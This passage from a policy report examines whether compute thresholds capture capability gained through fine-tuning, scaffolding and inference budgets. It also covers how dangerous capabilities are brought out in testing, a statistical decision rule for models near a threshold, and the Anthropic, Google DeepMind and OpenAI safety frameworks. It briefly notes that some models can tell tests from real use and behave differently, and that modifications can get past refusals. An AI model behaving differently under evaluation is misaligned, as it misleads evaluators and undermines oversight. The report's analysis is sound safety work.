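3. Estimate the compute C′ at which an unmodified model would reach the second score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The model in the earlier example was trained with 8×10^25 FLOP. A modification with a gain of 5 would make it perform on the tested task like an unmodified model trained with 4×10^26 FLOP, four times California's threshold. A gain of only 1.25 would be enough for it to match an unmodified model at the threshold.

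The third step is the hard one, since nobody trains a model with 4×10^26 FLOP just to check the estimate. Researchers instead fit a curve to the scores of existing models. The usual choice is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts low, rises steeply and levels off near full marks. Suppose the fitted curve for one test is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5 × (x − 25)))

where x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute. An unmodified model then scores 50 percent at 10^25 FLOP, 79.5 percent at 8×10^25 and 81.8 percent at 10^26. If fine-tuning lifts the example model to 91.7 percent, solving for x gives about 26.6. That is 4×10^26 FLOP, so the gain is 5.

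On this curve, the gain of 1.25 that separates the model from California's threshold corresponds to 2.3 percentage points. Repeating a test can change a score by more than that. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites an experiment on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 real software repairs, in which the scores from ten runs of an unchanged setup spread over 2.2 to 6 points. A single test result therefore can't show whether a modification has closed a gap this small.

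Estimates also become unstable near the top of the curve. In the same example, a modified score of 97 percent implies a gain of 26, and a score of 98 percent implies 49.

Davidson and colleagues mostly looked for cases where a small modified model had beaten a larger unmodified one, rather than fitting curves. The ratio of the two models' training compute then gives a lower bound on the gain from the modification. In one case, a model with 6 billion parameters produced 100 answers to each maths problem, and a fine-tuned copy, called a verifier, picked the best. Together they outscored a 175-billion-parameter model that had no verifier. The larger model had taken about 26 times more compute to train, so the gain was equivalent to increasing training compute by more than about 26 times.

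A more direct method is to train models with and without a change and compare them. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes such an experiment on a shrunken version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The method works for changes to training itself but is affordable only at small scale.

### Why a gain on one task does not carry over to another

Compute-equivalent gain compares how much a modification helps on a task with how much extra training compute helps on the same task. Both effects vary between tasks. A large gain can mean that the modification helps a lot or that extra compute barely helps on that task.

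InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model fine-tuned to follow instructions, shows how widely the gain can vary between tasks. Davidson and colleagues put its gain above 3,900 when people judged how well it followed instructions and above 130 on some language tests, but found no gain on many others. Similarly, teaching a model to use a calculator improves arithmetic and little else.

Fine-tuning for one subject can make a model worse at another. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) reports that training on a small set of maths problems raised accuracy on similar problems but lowered it on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions.

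Gains also vary with model size. *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* summarises experiments in which two improvements to training methods account for 91 percent of the efficiency gain when the results are extrapolated to large models, because their benefit grows with scale. The benefit of post-training changes can also grow with scale. Davidson and colleagues note that asking a model to reason step by step usually helps larger models more than smaller ones.

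A regulator who reads that a modification is "worth five times the compute" should ask which task and which model the figure comes from. A gain on school mathematics is weak evidence that the same change would help somebody make a pathogen. Two researchers working with SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk, recommended measuring performance directly on tasks relevant to dangerous capabilities. Eli and Joel had tried to make a forecast from the 2023 estimates, but concluded that the data were insufficient.

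### Estimates from 2023 and 2025

Davidson and colleagues reviewed modifications that other researchers had published. Most had a gain above 5 and some above 20. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1 percent of the original training compute, but some methods made each use of the model much more expensive. These are some of their estimates:

| Modification | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use |
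|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Above 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Above 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| A scaffold that explores and tests several solutions | Above 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
| A verifier that picks from 100 answers | Above 26 on maths problems | About 0.05% | 200 times |
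| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on science tests, above 67 on maths tests | About 10% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

Even the most compute-intensive fine-tuning in the table would raise the example model's training compute only from 8×10^25 to 8.8×10^25 FLOP, which is still below California's threshold.

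These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and the researchers whose papers they relied on had reasons to choose tests that suited their methods. Some comparisons also exaggerated the gains. The estimate for step-by-step reasoning used PaLM, a large Google model trained on too little text for its size, and figures from another set of models were much lower. More importantly, developers now build several of these methods into a model before releasing it, so a model that already reasons step by step and uses tools can't gain from adding those methods again.

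Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates the effect of a newer method, reasoning training, in which a developer trains a model to work through problems at length before answering. It fits a sigmoid to the scores of one developer's models, then finds the compute that would match the reasoning model's score. OpenAI's o1 improved on GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, by as much as a roughly 9-fold increase in compute would have on GPQA Diamond. Across the tests and models examined, gains were equivalent to using 1 to 100 times the compute, with a central estimate of about 10 times.

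Reasoning training probably added less than 20 percent to the compute of the models concerned. If the developer of the example model added the full 20 percent, total compute would rise to 9.6×10^25 FLOP, just under California's threshold. With a gain of 9, the model would answer science questions about as well as an unmodified model trained with 7.2×10^26 FLOP.

These estimates are rough because Epoch AI had to guess which older model each reasoning model came from, and because the reasoning models also wrote much longer answers. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 10 to 20 times more text when it used extended thinking. Epoch AI attributed about half of the gain to the training and half to the longer thinking. Because gains multiply, a tenfold total gain means that training and longer thinking each contributed a factor of about 3.

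The benefit was also uneven. About 10 percent of the benchmarks that Epoch AI checked showed essentially no improvement. The weak cases included benchmarks for creative writing and for guessing where a photograph was taken. Maths improved a lot, possibly because a computer can check the answers and provide feedback during training.

### Gains that come from outside the model

The original training run is only one place where capability can come from. Researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed a way to classify the others. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define a "non-model gain" as a capability improvement that does not stem from pre-training (the main training run) or from standard post-training (the usual further training before release). They divide these gains into three types:

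- **Inference gain** comes from giving the model more inference compute.
- **Systems gain** comes from enhancements added after standard post-training, such as scaffolding, tools, elaborate prompts and fine-tuning for a narrow use.
- **Asset gain** comes from combining the model with something its developer and testers do not have, such as classified data, government expertise or specialised hardware.

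Under these definitions, most of the effect that Epoch AI measured is partly a model gain and partly an inference gain. Reasoning training counts toward the model because it is now a standard part of development, but the longer thinking it allows counts as inference.

Goemans and colleagues use this classification to argue that rules aimed at models are becoming less effective. Safeguards based on pre-release tests fit the risk only if the tests find most of what people will later be able to do with the model. As more capability comes from outside the model, the developer's tests find a smaller share of it. A developer can try many scaffolds but can't anticipate all the ones customers will build, and once somebody publishes a good design, others can copy it for free. Testers also can't measure an asset gain without the asset.

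Rules that concentrate on the strongest models face another difficulty, because a weaker model can sometimes catch up by using more computation at inference. Goemans and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model that people can download and run themselves. It outperformed Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Safeguards on the stronger model don't stop someone who can get the same result from an open model.

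Critics might reply that the original model still limits what any scaffold can achieve. Many of the best-known examples do use leading models, including Big Sleep, a Google system that found a previously unknown software vulnerability. Goemans and colleagues accept that rules for models remain necessary, but they argue that modifications let more people reach a given level of danger, even if the strongest models still set the upper limit. They also say that most systems built on top of models do not meaningfully advance what AI can do.

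The argument seems strongest for inference, where there are good measurements, and is weakest for restricted assets. To show that such assets might matter, Goemans and colleagues cite the 2023 review's thousandfold gain from specialised data. But the review's gains of that size came from scientific papers and human feedback, which don't resemble classified data, and Davidson and colleagues thought some of their own largest estimates were implausibly high.

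Regulators are also poorly placed to notice these changes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on compute figures reported by developers, and that none had an independent technical way to check whether someone had used fine-tuning or distillation to get around a threshold.

### Limits on fine-tuning across thousands of open models

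If fine-tuning could raise any model to any level, training compute would be almost useless as a trigger. In February 2026, researchers at Harvard and Stanford published the largest study of whether compute still limits what further training can achieve, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026). They collected scores for about 5,000 open models and tested more than 2,000 others. Many were fine-tuned versions of the same original models, made by different people with different methods.

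For each of six benchmarks, they estimated the score that 98 percent of models with a given amount of pre-training compute stay below. They used this instead of the highest score because a few models had freakish results. The fitted limit is again a sigmoid:

limit = y₀ + L × σ(a + bz)

In this formula, z is the base-10 logarithm of the original model's training compute, and σ is the standard S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. The limit starts at y₀ and levels off at y₀ + L. At 10^24 FLOP, the limit was 83 percent on a test of following instructions, 54 percent on difficult school competition maths, and 42 percent on graduate-level science questions.

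To see how well the limits lasted, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard models into four periods ending in March 2025, then fitted each limit on one period and tested it on the next. On the four benchmarks covering broad knowledge, science questions and several kinds of reasoning, the share of new models below the limit stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 percent. On the other two benchmarks, more than the intended 2 percent of new models beat the old limit in maths, and there was a smaller shift in instruction following.

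The limits also mostly held for the additional, newer models that Zhang and colleagues tested, which came out between April 2024 and March 2026. Maths was again the main exception. Its limit rose mostly for models with a lot of training compute, with little sign of a general rise among models with less.

Over the study period, the estimated limit for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3 to 94 percent on maths, but only from 15 to 52 percent on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. These comparisons hold the number of parameters fixed, but not compute, so part of the rise may reflect newer small models that had trained on more text.

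The original models already scored close to the limit on MMLU-Pro, so fine-tuning could add little. On maths and instruction following, they scored far below it. This is fairly good evidence that training compute still restricts how much a small amount of fine-tuning can improve knowledge, but much weaker evidence for skills where a computer can check the answer. Some dangerous capabilities probably belong to each category. Help with biology depends heavily on knowledge, whereas a program can often check whether a cyberattack has worked.

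The leaderboard tests models without elaborate scaffolding, so the study's results don't measure systems gains and cover little very long reasoning. Most open models in the data also used far less compute than the models near California's threshold. Zhang and colleagues found that a sigmoid also fitted the science scores of leading closed models, but they had fewer of those models. An unusual new training method could break the pattern, since the study's estimated limit reflects only what people have tried so far.

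### Changing only the inference budget

The clearest recent gains come from giving the same model more computation per task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) varied the number of tokens a model could use before testers stopped it. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising this limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on two software engineering benchmarks by about 25 percent. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, raising the limit to 5 million tokens improved performance by about 22 percent.

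The effect was larger on long cybersecurity tasks. AISI measures performance on these by time horizon, the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that a model completes 80 percent of the time. Among the strongest models, a twentyfold increase in computation, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, raised the horizon about sevenfold, from about 2 hours to about 14.

This costs little compared with training. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, 50 million tokens cost $250 per task, while the smaller budget costs $12.50. Training the example model would cost about $110 million at the $2 per chip-hour used earlier. But the $250 recurs with every task, so a large budget is more practical for someone who needs one successful attack than for a company with millions of customers.

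A low token budget can completely hide a model's ability. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI also found that the number of tokens a task needs grows roughly in line with the time it takes a person, so a low budget runs out first on the longest tasks, which are often the ones that matter most for safety.

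Published scores come from evaluations with very different inference budgets. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) converts the limits in public evaluations into tokens and finds that they range from 473,000 to 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark, a difference of about 34 times. Two models with the same published score may therefore have had very different chances to show their capabilities.

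More computation does not always help. On HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that models benefit most when they can check their work, for instance by running code, and least when they get little feedback. Older models also gain less, as AISI also found in cybersecurity tests with Irregular, an AI security company. A margin based on last year's models could therefore be too small for this year's.

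### Changing only the scaffold

Estimates of what a scaffold adds range from almost nothing to tens of percentage points. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports some of the largest ("harness" is another word for scaffold). On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68 percent of tasks in the SWE-Agent scaffold but only 34 percent in a general-purpose one. GPT-5 solved 46 percent in the first and 12 percent in the second.

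Liu and Han found much smaller differences between three scaffolds that programmers use. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model little more than a command line. They also repeated identical runs to measure how much scores varied by chance. On a set of 445 tasks, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average.

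There were exceptions in both directions. OpenCode trailed the other scaffolds by 8 to 9 points with one model, but led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks with another. The choice of scaffold often affected cost more than scores. For some models the most expensive scaffold cost under 10 percent more than the cheapest, and for another it cost three to four times as much.

Several other comparisons support the smaller estimates. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks and found that the scaffold explained 0.3 percent of the variation in success, compared with 2.7 percent for the model and 32 percent for the task. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) found that, on 36 AI research tasks, changing the scaffold changed each model's best-of-three score by at most 0.035. In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), METR, a research organisation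 that measures the length of tasks AI can complete, compared its own simple scaffolds with specialised products from Anthropic and OpenAI. The specialised products did not seem to do better.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that success rates for the same model differed by no more than 8 points across scaffolds, while the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. *BankerToolBench* (2026) reports a similar pattern in investment banking work, where scaffolds had a fairly modest effect on quality and a substantial effect on speed and cost.

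Some recent results are larger. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) found substantial differences among seven scaffolds with the model held fixed, and one scaffold had the highest average with all three models tested. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists GPT-4o scores that rise from 23.2 to 38.8 percent with a better scaffold. For comparison, replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the later Opus 4 in one scaffold raised the score from 49 to 73.2 percent.

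Much of the disagreement probably comes from how bad the worse scaffold is. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1 percent with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4 percent with a complete one. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found tentative evidence that scaffolds made for a specific benchmark can beat a general-purpose one. Time limits also matter. In *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), most of the gap between scaffolds disappeared when testers allowed more time, which suggests the better scaffold was mainly faster.

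For ordinary software work, then, testing a model in a competent scaffold probably reveals most of what scaffolding can add, but testing it in a poor one may underestimate the model by tens of points.

A scaffold built for one narrow task can still make a large difference. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, asked strong models to write scaffolds for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, without changing the weaker model. The task was to work out what people in a story know, believe or want. The strong models saw 195 example questions and could revise their scaffolds repeatedly. The best scaffold raised average accuracy from 49 to 91 percent.

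Most of this gain came from ordinary computer code that took over work the weaker model did unreliably. On one benchmark, the scaffold had found rules that gave the answers. That result may be poor evidence of the weaker model's own ability, but a regulator should care about what the whole system can do. Gains were smaller for a stronger target model, and errors remained on the hardest questions, such as those about what one person thinks another believes.

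Scaffolding can also make results worse. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a scaffold with several cooperating copies of a model reduced accuracy from 84.9 to 67.9 percent on social bias test questions whose answers were given in the text.

### Changing only the fine-tuning

Controlled experiments on fine-tuning are harder to apply to the largest models because researchers usually run them on small ones. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) compares models trained with 11 different amounts of compute, each fine-tuned on the same number of puzzles. The largest amount was 6.5×10^19 FLOP, about 1.5 million times less than California's threshold.

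Training on the correct moves alone improved the first attempt at every scale. But when each model had 16 attempts, the benefit shrank as the models got larger. For larger models, part of the first-attempt gain came from making the model more likely to start with a solution it could already have found with more tries. Adding worked reasoning to the training examples gave better results over 16 attempts, especially on harder puzzles. Someone who already allows many attempts may therefore gain less from fine-tuning on moves alone than the single-attempt score suggests.

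Improvements from fine-tuning can also depend on the scaffold used in training. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah and colleagues, who found that models fine-tuned on records of work in one scaffold lost as much as 29 points in another. Fine-tuning cannot always replace a scaffold, either. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes attempts to train models to imitate one that had a scaffold. Models of the same size performed worse than the model they imitated, although larger ones could narrow or close the gap.

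Further training by the original developer can have a bigger effect. When AISI tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the newer one completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. A developer can therefore make a significant advance without announcing a new model.

These results all concern a model's abilities. Modifications can also weaken the safeguards that stop a model from carrying out dangerous requests, and compute-equivalent gain does not measure that weakening.

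### Adding several gains together

Users rarely make only one modification. If three modifications each have a gain of 3 and work independently, their gains multiply to 27. Davidson and colleagues suspected that the combined gain is usually lower, because modifications for the same task tend to fix the same weaknesses. Eli and Joel named how gains combine as one of the main questions that experiments still had to answer.

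Recent results give some reason to expect the gains from different modifications to overlap. A better scaffold and a longer time limit partly substitute for each other, as do simple fine-tuning and repeated attempts. Epoch AI's estimate of 10 for reasoning models already includes longer thinking, so multiplying it by a separate gain for longer thinking would count part of the effect twice. But some changes reinforce each other, as when reasoning training makes a model better at using a large inference budget.

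This uncertainty hardly matters for the example model. If the three modifications overlap completely, the combined gain is 3 and the model performs like one trained with 2.4×10^26 FLOP. If they are independent, it performs like one trained with about 2.2×10^27 FLOP. Both figures are above California's threshold. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, the range is 3×10^25 to 2.7×10^26 FLOP, so these estimates alone are not enough to tell whether the modified model performs like one above the threshold.

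## Testing a model that lies close to the line

Estimates of how much modifications can add to a model's capabilities rarely settle which side of a threshold it is on, so someone has to test it. When the score is close to the threshold, the tester also has to allow for error in the score and for improvements that arrive before the next test.

### Turning a danger into a score

Companies define their thresholds in terms of harm. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July sets one at AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Before testing for this, someone has to specify who receives the help, what they must accomplish, how much help is significant, and what they could have done without the model.

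The last of these, the baseline, matters more as time passes. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses as its baseline a world with only the best AI models of 2023. If testers compared each model with whatever was public the month before, every new model could count as a small addition while the total help available kept growing.

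Some capabilities are very hard to define this way. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation. The company revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July, and conceded that it had "proven difficult to operationalize". If a legislature copied the second condition into law, a court would have to decide how fast AI would have advanced without automated research.

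Testers can't ask a novice to build a weapon, so they use proxies. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an association of large AI developers, describes three common approaches:

- A relative assessment compares the model's benchmark scores with those of a model already judged safe enough to release.
- A bottleneck assessment tests one skill that experts think stands between a novice and serious harm, such as carrying out laboratory procedures.
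- A threat simulation has people work through a harmless version of a large part of the task, with and without the model.

A relative assessment takes few resources and can clear a model that is plainly weaker than one already cleared. It provides little evidence about a model that outperforms every model tested before, which is the usual situation near a threshold. Bottleneck tests and simulations give stronger evidence but take longer and need experts or volunteers.

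A proxy can also become too easy. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra, released in September 2026, scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score doesn't show how much more the model can do. OpenAI also suspected that the answers had leaked into the training data, so it built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. It then had experts assess the model against a well-protected browser and operating system, a test much closer to what OpenAI's threshold describes.

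Finally, someone has to choose the proxy score that counts as dangerous, which is the threshold T in the rule below. Statistical methods cannot supply this score, because it depends on expert judgement about how test performance relates to harm.

### Bringing out the most the model can do

A model trained to refuse questions about pathogens may score close to zero on a biology test even if it could answer correctly without that training. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) therefore required testers to assume that someone might get around the refusals or steal the model, and to test versions without safety training. Testers also had to consider how much a realistic attacker could improve the model's performance with scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompts. At a minimum, they fine-tuned the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often.

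It is hard to say how much elicitation is enough. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, specified elicitation using 1 percent of compute. In October 2024 the company replaced that figure with a general requirement to match the effort it expected from potential adversaries, because it found that specific methods went out of date. The newer wording fits the threat better but is harder for outsiders to check. A regulator could make checking easier by requiring testers to disclose their token budgets, scaffolds and fine-tuning.

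Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also calls for scaffolding and extra inference compute in tests. For AI research, the company may instead count its own progress as evidence of what its models can do, because it doesn't expect outsiders to put much more effort into automating that research than it does itself. METR compared twelve company policies in December 2025 and found commitments on elicitation in seven of them.

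Some models can tell a test from real use and may behave differently when tested, so a low score is weaker evidence that they lack a capability.

The most thorough public example of elicitation before a release is *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), by Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI. In August 2025 OpenAI was about to publish the weights of gpt-oss, which would irreversibly allow anyone to fine-tune the model. The researchers first fine-tuned it themselves to make it as capable as they could in biology and in cybersecurity, then compared the result with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with strong open models from other developers.

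The fine-tuned model performed worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its "High" threshold in both areas. It may have slightly increased the biological capabilities available from open models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss did not reach "High" even after this training, and released it.

This design suits an open model because it tests what the model could become if someone hostile modified it. But the conclusion assumes that OpenAI had classified o3 correctly, since o3 was the main yardstick, and that nobody would later find much better ways to fine-tune gpt-oss. Testers of published weights have to allow for every later improvement in technique, whereas testers of a model that stays on the company's servers only have to allow for gains until the next test, when the company can still restrict it.

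### The decision rule

Suppose testers have a score from a well-elicited model. They should treat the model as over the line if

m + g + z·s ≥ T

Here m is the measured score, T is the threshold, and g is the gain they expect from modifications before the next test. The standard error, s, measures how much the score would typically vary by chance if they repeated the exercise. They choose z according to how cautious they want to be about that variation.

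For a test that counts solved tasks, the standard error is roughly √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share solved and n is the number of tasks. A model that solves 48 percent of about 280 tasks has a standard error of 3 percentage points. With only 20 tasks, as in OpenAI's second exploit test, the standard error for a model that solves half of them is about 11 points. The formula assumes that the tasks are independent, so the true error is larger if many of them test the same skill. The standard error also doesn't account for the possibility that the proxy is a poor measure of the danger, and adding tasks won't fix that.

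The expected gain g has to be in the same units as the score. Testers can estimate g by taking a model tested six months ago, repeating the test with today's tools and prompts, and counting the points gained. They should exclude gains from anything they already used in elicitation, such as a good scaffold or a large token budget, because m already includes those gains.

If a model's measured score is m = 48 and the line is at T = 60, with g = 8, s = 3 and z = 1.645, then m + g + zs = 48 + 8 + 4.9 = 60.9. The model counts as over the line, though its measured score is 12 points below it. If g is 7, the sum is 59.9 and the model counts as under.

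The model is the same in both results, and only a forecast has changed. The table shows how other choices affect the same case. Its third column gives the chance that the model's true score will reach 60 before the next test, assuming that errors are normally distributed and that the testers had no other information about the model.

| Change to the example | Sum | Chance of reaching 60 | Result |
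|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.9 | 9% | Over |
| Expected gain of 7 | 59.9 | 5% | Under |
| Four times as many tasks, so s = 1.5 | 58.5 | 0.4% | Under |
| Next test after three months instead of six, so g = 4 | 56.9 | 0.4% | Under |
| Expected gain of 7, itself uncertain by 4 points | 63.2 | 16% | Over |

The last row matters because forecasts of later gains are usually less certain than test scores. Testers can account for this by combining the two errors as √(3² + 4²) = 5, which gives 48 + 7 + 1.645 × 5 = 63.2. A developer who gives g as 7 with no range leaves out what may be the largest source of error in the calculation.

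A developer who sees m = 48 before choosing g also has a reason to choose 7. The testers should therefore fix g, z and T before they see the score. They should also report every run, because a model whose true score is exactly at the level the rule should catch has a 5 percent chance of passing one test by luck, but about a 40 percent chance of passing at least one of ten.

### What each kind of mistake costs

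If testers wrongly place a dangerous model under the line, people can use it without the stronger safeguards until someone notices the mistake or tests the model again. If they wrongly place a harmless model over the line, its developer pays for unnecessary safeguards, and some customers wait longer for the model or find that it refuses legitimate work.

z should reflect how the loss from a miss compares with the loss from a false alarm. Let p be the chance that the model will reach the threshold. It makes sense to treat the model as over the threshold when p times the loss from a miss exceeds (1 − p) times the loss from a false alarm. If the loss from a miss is 19 times as large, the break-even value of p is 1/20, or 5 percent, which corresponds to z = 1.645. If the two losses are equal, the break-even value is 50 percent and z is zero. A ratio of 99 to 1 gives a z of about 2.33.

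Using the conventional 5 percent level means treating one kind of error as 19 times as bad as the other, and that won't suit every duty. The ratio looks too low for a duty concerning help with a pandemic weapon, for example.

Even when the ratio is right, the rule produces false alarms, mostly for models fairly close to the line. With the values in the example, the rule counts any model that scores above about 47 as over the line. A model with a true score of 45 would reach only 53 by the next test, well short of 60, but it has about a one in four chance of scoring above the cutoff. For a model with a true score of 40, the chance is about 1 percent.

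### Anthropic's ASL-3 decision

In May 2025 Anthropic had to decide whether its ordinary safeguards, called ASL-2, were enough for Claude Opus 4. Under the policy then in force, a model could keep these safeguards only if the company could show that it was unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". If Anthropic couldn't show this, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. The test explicitly allowed for later modifications.

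The previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had passed. But according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons, so Anthropic decided to prepare the stronger ASL-3 safeguards for its next frontier model whether or not tests showed a need. Opus 4 then did clearly better on some proxy tasks. Some outside experts who probed it reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested.

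One test measured how much the model helped people with the task of acquiring biological weapons. According to *Primers • Claude 4*, a summary of the published results, participants without the model scored 25 percent on average and those with Opus 4 scored 63 percent. This was 2.53 times as high, below the threshold of 2.8. Anthropic judged the result "sufficiently close" that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 raised scores to 1.70 times the unaided level and remained at ASL-2.

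For the Opus 4 comparison, the summary gives both average scores as plus or minus 13 points. If these are standard errors, the ratio of 2.53 has a standard error of about 1.4. The rule then gives about 4.9, far above 2.8, even with no allowance for later gains. But Sonnet 4 would also count as over, at 3.2, because the uncertainty in the control group's score is enough to put it over 2.8. If the 13 points describe the spread between individual participants, and each group had ten people, the standard errors are much smaller. Opus 4 then comes out at about 3.3 and Sonnet 4 at about 2.2, which matches Anthropic's decisions. A regulator therefore needs to know which kind of range the results give.

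Anthropic's other tests of the two models included expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out dangerous behaviour), long virology tasks and questions about bioweapons. The combined results were consistent with the trial. Opus 4 was stronger on virus acquisition tasks and at using tools, while Sonnet 4 improved only modestly and did not approach the threshold.

The decision required Anthropic to guard the model against theft and misuse. Classifiers, separate models that read requests and answers in real time, blocked a narrow class of information about biological weapons. More than 100 security controls protected the weights, including limits on how fast data could leave the secure systems, according to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*. The company said it was still studying whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold and might remove or adjust the protections if it had not,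 but it had ruled out the need for the next level, ASL-4.

Preparing the safeguards early made it much easier to give the cautious answer. If a company waits for a firm result before it starts building classifiers, a bad result means months of delay, so the company has a strong incentive to find that the model is under the line.

### How the companies' rules have changed

Anthropic once used a fixed margin. Its 2023 policy set a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which, like compute-equivalent gain, counts better methods as extra training compute. The policy called for testing whenever effective compute grew fourfold, so the buffer covered the growth allowed between two tests and left a factor of 1.5 for error. On a logarithmic scale, this margin has the same structure as g plus z·s.

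In October 2024, the company replaced the sixfold buffer with informal forecasts, saying that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict precisely how large a buffer should be. It kept the fourfold trigger but raised the limit on accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements from three months to six, because testing every three months had left teams too little time to improve their methods. When a model came out just under a threshold, the officer in charge could also limit growth to less than fourfold until the stronger safeguards were ready.

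Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. *Section 2*, a summary of the tests on Claude Mythos Preview, describes placing less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on assessing overall risk.

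Under the July 2026 version, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly available models and its riskiest internal ones. It also publishes a separate analysis in two situations:

- when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has publicly analysed
- within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose risks, from misalignment or automated research, that significantly exceed those of earlier models

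The company has promised to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections for models that can help novices with chemical or biological weapons. For more advanced capabilities, it now asks for a strong argument that the risk is low instead of prescribing a list of safeguards.

The reports come at least as often as the old six-month tests, and they have to address how safeguards relate to capabilities. But an outsider could have calculated roughly whether effective compute had grown fourfold, whereas Anthropic itself judges whether a model is "significantly more capable". A model that improves through many small updates may never trigger a separate analysis. It would then be covered only in the next regular report, which does not have to include a fixed set of new tests.

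Google DeepMind's current framework, published in April 2026, comes closest to the decision rule. The company runs "early warning evaluations" and sets an alert threshold below each Critical Capability Level, the point at which a model could pose severe risk without safeguards. The alert is meant to trigger if the model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The alert threshold corresponds to T − g − z·s, though the framework does not specify a numerical distance. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or move the alert threshold.

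An alert leads to a closer assessment and a response plan, which usually means applying safeguards. But if Google DeepMind decides that the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. That is sensible when the threshold was set too low, but a company under pressure to release a model could use the same option to avoid acting on a correct warning. An outside reviewer should see the old threshold, the new one and the reason for the change.

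Google DeepMind carries out a full assessment before a model's first external release. It repeats the assessment for a later version that has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, if it believes the change could undermine its case that the risk is acceptable. Staff check various versions for such changes after a round of post-training, which catches the effects of the company's own fine-tuning fairly well. A customer's scaffold involves no new training by Google DeepMind, so the company would have to learn of it through monitoring after release.

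OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also calls for a new evaluation when the company significantly changes how it deploys an existing model, such as by publishing its weights or opening it to fine-tuning. This trigger is useful because a change in deployment can change what other people are able to do with the model, even when the model itself stays the same.

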